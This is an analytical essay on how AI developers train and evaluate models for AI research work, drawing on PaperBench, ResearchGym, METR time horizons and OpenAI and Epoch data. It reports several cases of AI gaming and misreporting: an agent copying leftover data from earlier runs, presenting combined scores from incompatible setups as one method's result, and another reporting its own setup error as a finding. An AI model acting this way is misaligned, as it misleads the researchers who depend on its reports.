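If every task contains a planted bug, the model can also assume there is a bug to find, which a researcher can't. A researcher whose experiment disappoints must first decide whether to suspect the code or the idea. A builder could teach this judgment by including bug-free recipes that perform poorly for other reasons, and penalizing the model for reporting bugs in them.

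Some bugs appear only when thousands of chips run together. Greenblatt accepts that demonstrating these may take a moderately large experiment, but he expects that developers can reproduce most important bugs with little compute, and that skill at finding bugs at small scale will carry over to larger scales.

### Reproducing a paper against a rubric

Finding a bug is a small part of a research project. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets a much longer task, which is to read a machine-learning paper, write all the code from scratch and reproduce the results. It uses 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and blocks access to the original code.

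Each paper has a tree-shaped rubric because no single number measures success at this task. The top level is the whole paper, the next level is its main contributions, and the branches end in requirements that a grader can mark as met or not met. The rubrics contain 8,316 such requirements, about 416 per paper. Some concern whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's.

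The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a paper has two contributions with weights of 3 and 1. For the first, the model writes the right code and runs it but gets the wrong result, so it meets two of three equally weighted requirements. It reproduces the second completely. Its score for the paper is (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 75%.

Before grading, a fresh machine runs the submitted code from the beginning, so the model can't pass off typed-in numbers as results. A language model then judges each requirement separately. The best affordable judge, o3-mini, agreed with human graders about 83% of the time.

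Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score in the main test, 21.0%. On three of the papers, o1 scored 26.6%, while the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours. These models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Using this design for training would be costly. Experts took several weeks to write each rubric with one of the paper's authors. At 2025 prices, a 12-hour attempt by o1 cost about $400 and grading it cost $66, so 64 rollouts on one paper would cost about $30,000. That is more than twelve times Mechanize's estimate for a typical training task. Starace and colleagues also offer a version in which the judge only reads the code, which cuts grading to about $10 per paper, but o1's scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated.

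The judge's mistakes would matter more in training than in testing. Random errors largely average out over 416 requirements. But if the judge regularly accepts a certain kind of plausible but broken code, reinforcement learning will make the model write more of it.

PaperBench also doesn't test whether a model can decide what to try. Each task gives the model a paper containing an idea that already worked, and the model only has to carry it out.

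### Improving on a published method

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) restores that decision. It takes recent papers and keeps the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods each paper compared against, but removes the paper's own method. The agent must devise a method that outperforms the older ones. The removed method's results show how well human experts did on the same problem.

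Few papers suit this approach. The researchers began with 1,387 candidates from 2025 conferences. A language model and some automatic filters reduced these to 90, mostly by excluding papers that had no public code or needed a lot of computing power, and people chose the final five. The researchers divided these five into 39 sub-tasks, such as different datasets, with one main sub-task per paper. They temporarily put each removed method back to confirm that the setup reproduced the published scores.

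An agent based on GPT-5 attempted every task three times, with one GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It could search the web, but the researchers blocked pages about the original papers. The table gives one measure from each main sub-task. Higher scores are better, and a run without a valid result counts as zero in the average.

| Task | Measure | Best older method | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Removed method |
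|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn new classes without forgetting old ones | Accuracy | 86.75 | 30.75 | 80.42 | 88.01 |
| Split materials-science text into tokens | F1 score | 83.50 | 14.08 | 42.25 | 84.90 |
| Match images with text when the queries change | Recall | 60.65 | 37.42 | 58.95 | 63.35 |
| Explain predictions about time series | Prediction difference | 0.448 | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.463 |
| Reuse past experience in reinforcement learning | Return | 3,395 | 580 | 1,407 | 4,102 |

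The agent beat the best older method in 1 of the 15 runs, by 11.5%, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. If the runs were independent, one success in 15 would be consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 32%. The low completion rate is firmer evidence that the agent was unreliable, because it is based on many more results.

The agent succeeded only on the time-series task, where it found a new method that beat the removed one on the measure in the table. But on the task's other main measure, the new method scored 0.525, worse than both the removed method (0.602) and the best older one (0.573).

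Garikaparthi and colleagues tested whether the agent lacked ideas or failed to carry them out. In one experiment, they told it the main idea of the removed method. It still didn't beat the older methods, which suggests that it struggled with execution. On the reinforcement-learning task, the agent described the idea correctly but wrote a generator that never produced any data. But the hint helped on the tokenization task, where the score rose from 42.25 in the best ordinary run to 75.7, so knowing what to try also mattered.

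The agent's own ideas were repetitive. In more than 20 runs on the task about learning new classes, every method combined the same two ingredients under a different name. Progress usually stopped after about nine hours, and spending another 12 hours and $10 didn't improve the best runs.

The researchers also tested two later models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, giving each its developer's own coding agent and 24 hours per task. Claude completed 43.2% of the sub-tasks and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 62.6%. Averaged over each main sub-task's measures, neither model beat the best older method on any task. In one run, the training crashed, but Claude kept checking a log file that had stopped changing eight hours earlier. It noticed the frozen timestamp but decided that the output was probably delayed.

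Claude also cheated by copying data that earlier runs had left on the machine. In another case, it combined the best scores of two incompatible setups and reported them as the results of one method. Garikaparthi and colleagues use a separate agent to check each run's logs and file changes for such cheating.

Models have improved since then. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, the best ones kept making progress for days, so they probably have much less trouble sustaining a long series of experiments than GPT-5 did. The *Frontis-MA1* model matched or beat seven of ten published scientific results, which supports the same conclusion. Neither test shows how a late-2026 model would do on ResearchGym, where feedback is slower and the agent has to choose its own direction.

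The environment is also a poor place to start training. Garikaparthi and colleagues say that only frontier models can achieve anything on it. If the reward were 1 for beating the best older method and 0 otherwise, all of GPT-5's runs on four of the five tasks would have scored zero, and it would have learned nothing from them under GRPO. Sampling 64 rollouts could produce an occasional success, but at 12 hours each they would take up to 768 GPU-hours per task. Rewarding completed sub-tasks would give a steadier signal, but the model would learn more about filling in a table of results than about finding a better method.

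### Decisions about very large training runs

All four designs work because mistakes cost little. When Patel asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast which part of AI research is hardest to verify, Greenblatt said it was probably decisions about large experiments. A developer can train a model at full scale only a few times, and it has to decide in advance which changes to include. METR likewise notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before it can tell how good a new pretraining method is. Improvements to later stages of training, or to running finished models, are often cheaper to check.

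Patel objected that some of the most valuable ideas are slow and expensive to test. His example was scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's loss falls as its developers add parameters, data and computing power. To find such a law, researchers must train many models of different sizes and work out how to compare them. The main benefit comes later, when the law helps someone train a much larger model well. A reward for lowering nanoGPT's loss does not encourage a model to start this kind of research.

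Such a reward could even favour the wrong choice. As a made-up example, let C be the computing power relative to a small run, and suppose recipe A has a loss of 3.28 × C^−0.05 and recipe B a loss of 3.35 × C^−0.055.

| Computing power | Loss with recipe A | Loss with recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.280 | 3.350 |
| 10 | 2.923 | 2.952 |
| 100 | 2.605 | 2.600 |
| 10,000 | 2.070 | 2.019 |

A grader that tests recipes only at the smallest size rejects recipe B, although B is better with more than about 68 times as much computing power. This can matter in practice, because in research cited by METR, the largest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale.

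Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a shallower field than mathematics. He said that scaling laws are easy to explain, and that progress depends less on deep concepts than on a feel for which experiments will work and how to set them up. He agreed that models still lack much of this feel. His reply addresses how hard such an idea is to understand, but it doesn't answer Patel's point about the cost of testing it, since even a simple idea can need a hundred training runs to confirm.

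Greenblatt also suggested ways to lower the cost. Models could practise by doing small fine-tuning runs on large models as well as by training tiny models from scratch. Developers often learn later whether a model's advice on a real experiment was good, and can then turn that experiment into a training task. Researchers could also get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

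Prediction would make a good task. In the example, B trails A by 0.070 at the smallest size but by only 0.028 at ten times that size, so a careful researcher could guess that B will overtake A. A developer could train both recipes at 100 times the smallest size, store the results and ask models to predict them after running only small experiments. The developer would pay for the large runs only once, however many rollouts used the results. This would teach models to judge someone else's proposals, which is easier than deciding what to propose.

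Little public work has tested whether small-scale practice teaches models good judgement about large runs. The best speedrun models handle noise carefully, which is encouraging because planning a large run requires the same care. But we don't know whether they learned this from small research tasks or from the rest of their training. Muon's success at scale shows that a method that works in small runs can also work in large ones, but not that a model can predict which methods will.

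Small tasks may even teach bad habits, such as trying thousands of variants and keeping the best, which someone in charge of a $100 million training run can't do. METR's agents had constant access to 32 GPUs, and experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. An environment could discourage this habit by penalizing the model for each experiment, much as Tian and Yang penalized running time.

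Simplified tests can also mislead. During one speedrun, Kimi K3 used a small numerical simulation to design a cleaner version of a calculation inside the optimizer, but the loss was slightly worse when it tried the new version in real training. The gap between the simulation and the 124-million-parameter model being trained was tiny compared with the gap between that model and a frontier model.

A developer could test transfer by training two copies of a model, one with small research tasks and one without. Both copies would then choose between options for past large runs whose results the developer already knows. Greenblatt expects the transfer to be good but "not amazing". He also thinks developers have already made decisions about large runs less important by training smaller models more often, giving up some final performance for more chances to learn from mistakes.

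## Checking which research skills models have acquired

A model can do well on its training tasks and still be of little use to a researcher. The tasks may all be alike, or work that scores well may not be good enough for a colleague to accept. To check whether training has produced a usable skill, an evaluator has to give the model new work, judge the result by the standards of the people who need it, and count the human time spent.

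The success rate the model needs depends on that human time. Suppose a task would take a researcher h hours, the model succeeds with probability p, and instructing the model and checking its work take c hours. If a failed attempt is worthless and the researcher then does the task by hand, delegating takes c + (1 − p)h hours of the researcher's time on average, so it saves time when c is less than ph. For a three-hour task and a success rate of 46%, the researcher can spend up to 83 minutes on instructions and checking. At 25% the limit is 45 minutes, and at 79% it is 142 minutes.

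A researcher can test a new kernel against the old one in minutes, so a model that writes kernels may be useful even if its success rate is low. But checking a written analysis can take nearly as long as doing it, and an unnoticed mistake may do more harm than the analysis does good.

### What OpenAI measured

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent workday. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the people worked. By October the average had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At list prices, the median researcher's daily agent use cost a little over $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October.

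Running time measures activity, so an agent that keeps checking a dead log file, as Claude did on ResearchGym, adds to the total. Still, heavy use is some evidence that the agents are helpful. So is a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, though the trade was hypothetical.

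The company's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, came out on November 18 and covers results in more detail. OpenAI estimated how often agents finished, without human help, the research tasks people gave them.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users).

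### How OpenAI classified success

OpenAI said in the September report that it used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that labels the outcome of other agents' work, on tasks for which it could find out what had happened. It sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and omitted from its chart any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

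Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can make the measured success rate too high or too low. If 100 tasks have clear outcomes and 46 of them are successes, the measured rate is 46%. If another 40 tasks have unclear outcomes, the true rate across all 140 could be anywhere from 33% to 61%.

Classifier errors matter most when success is rare. Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures. A true success rate of 4% would be measured as 13%, because many failures would be counted as successes, while a true rate of 31% would be measured as 35%. A 10% error rate is plausible, since the o3-mini judge in PaperBench agreed with human graders only about 83% of the time.

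The September and November figures also differ in what counts as success. In September OpenAI included tasks that agents finished with help, which made up over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures cover only unaided work. If half of the successes still needed help in October, an unaided rate of 35% would mean that agents finished about 70% of these tasks with or without help.

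The improvement since March could also have come from researchers changing what they delegated. Suppose agents always complete 70% of monitoring tasks and 10% of difficult coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 22% to 60% of the work, and difficult coding makes up the rest, the overall success rate doubles from 23% to 46% without any agent getting better. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between January and August, with notable growth in technical help and run monitoring. But researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to hide real improvement. OpenAI could settle this by applying October's success rates for each kind of work to March's mix.

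### METR's time horizons

The evaluator METR avoids a changing mix of tasks by choosing the tasks itself. Its main measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

Some of the tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended research engineering problems that METR published in 2024. The best agents at the time scored about four times as high as human experts when each had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with a total of 32.

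METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of 2, 4 and 8 hours give a task length of 4 hours. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and relies on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks. Each model then makes six attempts per task. People review suspicious runs for reward hacking, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length:

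p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A model succeeds on about half of the tasks at its time horizon, but it usually either succeeds or fails consistently on any given task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A researcher who could identify in advance the tasks it reliably completes could therefore delegate those quite safely.

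By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements of time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, were unreliable above 16 hours. When a model completes most of the longest tasks available, its horizon lies somewhere beyond them, and small changes in the data can greatly change the estimate. METR's update of November 20 therefore added much longer tasks, along with some that are harder to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold in a year. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

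Those people have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start with little knowledge of the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, so someone who already knows the code could finish a "27-hour" task sooner.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

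METR bases its task lengths only on the times of people who succeeded. If one person finishes a task in four hours and three others give up, the task is probably harder than its four-hour label suggests. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could also change the doubling time.

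### A 27-hour horizon and a two-hour one

OpenAI's agents, working for its own researchers, failed on most tasks of two to four hours. METR's curve gives a rough way to compare the two results. If tasks in OpenAI's two bands typically take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, success rates of 46% and 35% respectively imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October. The March figures imply about 50 minutes, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months by this estimate. However, each curve is fitted to only two points, and the mix of tasks had changed.

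The gap is wider at higher reliability. The same curve puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at only about 16 minutes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a similar comparison using data from OpenAI and Google. He calculated that estimates based on METR's tests were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He inferred the METR-based estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rather than from METR measurements of the same models. His exact ratios therefore deserve less confidence than the existence of a large gap.

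Part of the gap could come from tasks that no agent could finish alone, for example because the researcher's request was unclear or the agent lacked permission to use a machine. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were like this, agents would have succeeded on 54% and 41% of the remaining tasks in the two bands. The 80% horizon on those remaining tasks would then be about 33 minutes, twice as long as before but still very short.

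The kind of work probably explains more. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas a request from a colleague often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can do well-specified engineering, but weaker evidence that it can do an afternoon of a researcher's ordinary work.

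### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, including planning research projects and designing graphics. Its graders score each result by hand against a rubric that sets the standard for an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could comfortably hand the task to the model. In an October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

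In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a November test of six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Ordinary benchmarks evidently did not measure a difference that mattered to the people who needed the work.

A score of 82% doesn't mean a model is 82% of the way to replacing an employee. The points it misses may be the hardest, and one serious fault can make the work unusable. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each of them 95% of the time, its average score would be 95%, but it would meet all 20 in only 36% of attempts.

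Epoch's averages can also understate progress, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

Epoch studies AI but doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks provide little evidence of models' skill with kernels or training infrastructure. They are more useful for judging skills that any research group needs, such as planning a study, interpreting the results and presenting them.

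### The record in each phase of research

The best evidence of strong skill is in the building phase. METR's results on coding and optimization agree with *Infrathon*, in which Claude Opus 5.5 beat a human design on one task. However, the 25% success rate for inference and serving code shows that this skill does not yet cover all the engineering that OpenAI needs. The setting is a likelier explanation for the low rate than a weakness in core software engineering, which is how Udinmwen (2026) interprets it in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Serving code has to work inside a large system with many users, and a change that is correct in isolation can slow down or break something else. *Infrathon* gives some support for this explanation, because dividing the time among several short runs hurt results only a little on single operations but a good deal on complete systems.

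Agents are also useful for running experiments. Besides the 79% success rate for monitoring, OpenAI has seen its researchers ask one another for technical help less often. Posts in one of the main internal support channels fell, and to OpenAI's knowledge the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. Several teams noticed fewer visitors at their sessions for troubleshooting colleagues' experiments, and one team ended its sessions. This is better evidence than running time, because researchers with an urgent problem have good reason to go wherever they can get it solved. It also doesn't depend on an AI classifier.

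OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company's records began in January 2025. The company's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents don't account for the whole increase.

Results on analysis are mixed. In Epoch's November test, two Claude models analysed a data center as well as a contractor would, but models struggled to pick out the key findings of research projects. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup first, and an environment with planted bugs could teach that judgement.

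Models have had even more trouble designing research. When METR asked models to invent new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At Epoch, models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. They tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

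In interviews, OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in generating ideas. These are insiders' impressions, and they don't establish how much of the thinking Codex did. But pretraining research is central to AI development, so even a modest contribution there may matter more than many finished coding tasks.

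Models have had little testing on deciding what to work on, and there is little evidence that they do it well. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement. OpenAI's finding that high-level planning took up a minimal share of the agents' output is weak evidence by itself, because the share was measured in tokens, and an agent may write 50,000 tokens of code to carry out a decision that takes 200 tokens to state.

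Models can handle some routine parts of communicating research, such as making Epoch's basic charts. But when Fable 5.1 designed a graphic from examples of Epoch's style, it included too much information, while a human designer made the point with a simple chart. OpenAI's researchers also complained of "AI slop". When an author saves time by producing text that is slow to read, readers have to do extra work, which a count of finished tasks doesn't include.

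### Whether the strongest skills have the best graders

If training environments produced these skills, models should be best at work that a grader can score reliably and cheaply. The record broadly fits.

| Work | How easily a grader can score it | Results in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up self-contained code | Easily, by testing the output and timing it | Models usually match or beat the people METR tested |
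| Monitoring training runs | Fairly easily, once the run's outcome is known | 79% success without help at OpenAI |
| Writing inference and serving code | Easily for speed, less so for effects on a live system | 25% success without help at OpenAI |
| Interpreting an experiment | With a known answer or an expert | Contractor level on one Epoch task, serious mistakes on others |
| Designing an evaluation | Only with experts' judgement | METR's staff found no useful designs |
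| Choosing a research direction | Slowly, sometimes only after a large training run | People still decide |

Serving code fits the pattern least well. A program can measure how fast a model answers and whether its answers are correct, and developers have a commercial reason to train for this work. A good grader for a single part is evidently not enough when the difficulty lies in the whole system. A developer could build a better environment by copying its serving system and replaying real traffic, but each rollout would need far more hardware than a rollout on a kernel task.

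Routine charts are an exception in the other direction, because models can now make acceptable ones even though people judge them partly by eye. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, though they remain weaker there. This improvement could come from transfer, better pretraining, or training with rubrics that developers haven't described.

Rubrics may be a poor way to teach the missing judgement as long as language models are the graders. In METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and in Epoch's, they rated their own output above better human work. A grader with that bias would reward a model for what it already does.

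The pattern may also partly reflect how the skills are measured. Work that is easy to score in training is also easy to test, and evaluators often hold it to a lower standard. A program only has to pass its automated tests, while an evaluation design must be useful to an expert. The gap between the two skills would probably shrink if programs also had to be ones that METR's staff wanted to use. METR found that agents do substantially worse under holistic scoring, which is consistent with this.

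Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. Suppose 70% of training runs finish without trouble, and an agent that watches a healthy run always counts as successful. An agent that handled only 30% of the other runs would then score 79% overall. These numbers are made up, and OpenAI's monitoring tasks may be harder than this, but the published percentages don't rule it out. It would be useful to test people on the same tasks for comparison, since researchers don't finish everything they start either.

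Even a real difference in skill might have little to do with training environments. Developers haven't published how much of their training goes to each phase of research, so outsiders can't check whether models are better at the phases they trained on more. Pretraining data contains a vast amount of code but few records of how researchers decided what to try, so models might have become better at coding than at choosing experiments even if developers had built environments for both.

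Companies also choose what to measure about themselves. OpenAI has a public deadline for an automated researcher, which gives it a reason to show steady progress, although it also published the poor result on serving code. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude was leading less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% by August. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and some of the ratings behind the figure come from Claude itself. The figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. Outside access doesn't fully solve the problem, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of the company's acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

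Random assignment can remove several of these difficulties. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, participants had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others used the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Because everyone had the same task and METR assigned the models, neither a changing mix of work nor researchers' choices could explain the result.

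The pilot covered one task with a clear numerical score, in the phase where models were already strongest. There is much less evidence about how well models can help design an evaluation. The same experiment could test this skill if participants designed an evaluation and experts scored the results without knowing which model each person had used.

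## Whether AI research skill arrives before other abilities

Within AI research, models are strongest at tasks that a grader can score easily. It is a separate question whether they learn AI research before other kinds of work, such as accounting, law or mathematics, and whether developers' choice of training environments is the reason. By late 2026, models were ahead on several parts of AI research but not on the whole job. Their results in mathematics suggest that ease of checking explains the order in which abilities arrive at least as much as developers' wish to automate their own research does.

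### The case for research first

The argument has four premises:

1. Developers want AI research skill more than any other.
2. They have the experts and data for it in-house.
3. They can score much of the work automatically.
4. Models improve most at what they practise.

If all four are true, models get more and better practice in AI research than in other work, so they should learn it sooner.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research defended the first premise, saying that models are especially good at AI research because companies are trying very hard to make them so. Paleka (2025) goes further in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, arguing that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research. Until faster research stops being worthwhile, he sees no point in automating anything else except to raise or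 earn money. The reasoning is that a month spent teaching a model research may speed up work on every later skill, including bookkeeping, while a month spent teaching it bookkeeping only makes it a better bookkeeper.

The second premise could hold even if AI research isn't easy to automate. One contributor to an online forum thinks it isn't fundamentally much easier to automate than other remote work, but still expects it to be automated first, because companies will try it first and have more data and expertise for it. Paleka points out that an AI company knows what slows its researchers down, and can record what they type and train a model to imitate them. It would need permission to do the same at a bank or a hospital.

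For the third premise, Paleka lists research tasks that he thought developers could train models on directly in 2025. They include turning instructions into code, running experiments and fixing small deployment problems, looking for suspicious logic, spotting anomalies in data, and monitoring runs. The list has proved fairly accurate. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 79% of their monitoring tasks without help.

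Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues for the fourth premise but rejects the idea that automated research would quickly bring every other ability. He cites Mechanize's description of an engineer spending a week building an environment to fix one failure in a frontier model. He also points to models that outscored law graduates on the bar exam but lost at tic-tac-toe. In the kernel experiments, training helped most on tasks similar to the training tasks, which supports his view.

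Only the first two premises explain why AI research skill should arrive before skill at other work that is just as easy to score, because the third is not about what developers want.

Greenblatt's own views weaken the second premise. He told Patel that paying more human experts for data has not mattered much to recent progress. He said environments have improved since 2024 mainly because companies know better which ones to build and use AI to build them. He estimated that spending on computing is roughly 10 to 20 times spending on data. Patel replied that something can be essential even if it makes up a small share of spending, as oil does in the economy. If Greenblatt is right, having experts in-house gives AI research only a small head start, and a developer could build environments for other fields quickly once it decided to. It would still need to learn which tasks matter in those fields,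 whereas its staff already know this for AI research.

### Parts of the job and the whole job

A model can lead on most of the tasks in a job long before it can do the whole job, because it must be able to do every necessary task. The following table illustrates this with made-up dates.

| | First task | Second task | Third task | Last task | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Writing kernels, year 1 | Running experiments, year 2 | Interpreting results, year 4 | Choosing directions, year 9 | Year 9 |
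| Tax accounting | Reading documents, year 2 | Preparing returns, year 3 | Applying unusual rules, year 4 | Advising clients, year 6 | Year 6 |

Models can replace an accountant three years before they can replace a researcher, even though they can do more of the research tasks than the accounting tasks in years 1 and 2. An observer in those two years would say that research skill was arriving first.

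Most of the evidence that AI research skill arrives early concerns only parts of a researcher's job. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that AI systems were good enough at coding to automate a major component of AI research, which speeds up the people who do it. He did not say that the systems could replace those people. In August, Greenblatt thought models could match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but added that a mediocre researcher isn't much help.

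He expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and his median date for AI that beats people at every job is 2033. He also expects the second milestone to follow within about a year of the first. These forecasts are compatible because the gap between two median dates can differ from the median gap. Suppose three futures are equally likely, with research automated in 2030, 2031 or 2032 and every job automated in 2035, 2032 or 2033 respectively. The median dates are 2031 and 2033, two years apart, but the gaps in the three futures are five years, one year and one year, so the median gap is one year.

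Greenblatt doesn't expect AI to automate research before every other job, either. He guessed that AI would be able to replace Patel's video editors at around the time it fully automates AI research, though he said the date depends heavily on how much effort developers put into video understanding. This fairly modest version of the claim puts research ahead of the hardest jobs but not clearly ahead of an ordinary skilled one.

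### Abilities that researchers share with other workers

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that broad automation will probably come before automated research, because a model that could do a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs. Besides reasoning abstractly, researchers have to operate software, work with colleagues, keep long projects on course and often handle equipment.

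The essay's main example is the medical scientist. It takes 14 tasks from the US government's occupational database and classes six of them as needing only reasoning. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. For the essay, GPT-4.5 also sorted the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only reasoning, those that need complex computer use, and those that need someone to be physically present.

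This example is a poor guide to AI research, which requires no tissue samples or toxic materials. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, from the series *Situational Awareness*, answers this part of the objection by pointing out that AI researchers at leading companies can do their jobs entirely on computers, so a model can automate the work without robots. The model still needs computing power for experiments.

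For the remaining abilities, coordination and long projects, the objection depends on how well skills transfer. If keeping a month-long project on course is one general ability, a model that learns it in AI research can also use it in insurance or publishing, and AI will become able to do those jobs at about the same time. If models learn it separately for each kind of work, a developer could produce an AI researcher that was a poor insurance manager. The gap between METR's time horizons and OpenAI's own results favours the second view, because it shows that persistence on well-specified projects doesn't fully carry over even to everyday work at an AI company.

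Greenblatt thinks skills transfer more than that. He says it is hard to name a type of intellectual work, even one that is hard to score, in which models have not improved considerably since GPT-4. He also bets that most training environments for Anthropic's Mythos look very different from the work people give it. More transfer would narrow the gap between models' skill at AI research and their skill at other work, whatever developers chose to train. So the argument that AI research skill arrives first is strongest if skills transfer well within AI research, from small experiments to large ones, but poorly to other jobs.

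### The pull of paying customers

Epoch AI's essay also disputes that AI developers have the most to gain from automating research. US spending on all labour is about 20 times spending on research labour. Private research and development contributed about 0.2 percentage points of the 1.9% yearly growth in labour productivity between 1988 and 2022, and public research contributed about the same amount. Much of the benefit also went to companies other than the one that paid for the research. Epoch AI therefore expects automating ordinary office tasks to be more profitable for AI developers than automating research.

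These averages are a poor guide to an AI company's own research, because a better model can immediately help the people who built it, whereas discovering a drug doesn't make a company's chemists better at finding the next one. It is less certain that the AI company keeps this benefit. Dwarkesh Patel noted in December 2025 that the top three developers kept overtaking one another every month or so, and suspected that their advantages spread through hiring, rumours or reverse engineering.

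Suppliers are investing in environments for office work. In July 2026 the data company Mercor, then valued at $10 billion, bought Deeptune, according to Fortune (2026). Deeptune makes environments where agents practise using Excel, Salesforce and Slack, and had raised $43 million three months earlier. This training is consistent with Paleka's theory, which makes an exception for skills that earn money. But AI companies need many billions of dollars for chips, so the exception could cover a large share of what they train.

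Commercial demand favours the parts of AI research that models already do best. Customers pay for coding skill, which is also useful to researchers, but few customers need a model that can design a study of how losses change with scale.

### Training skills one at a time

Patel (2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, saw a different reason for doubt in the market for training environments. He observed that developers were training models in one skill after another, such as using browsers and building financial models in Excel. A company that expected to automate its best researchers soon wouldn't need to do this, because the automated researchers could find a way for models to learn on the job. Automating AI research also doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides. Patel concluded that developers expect their models to keep generalizing poorly.

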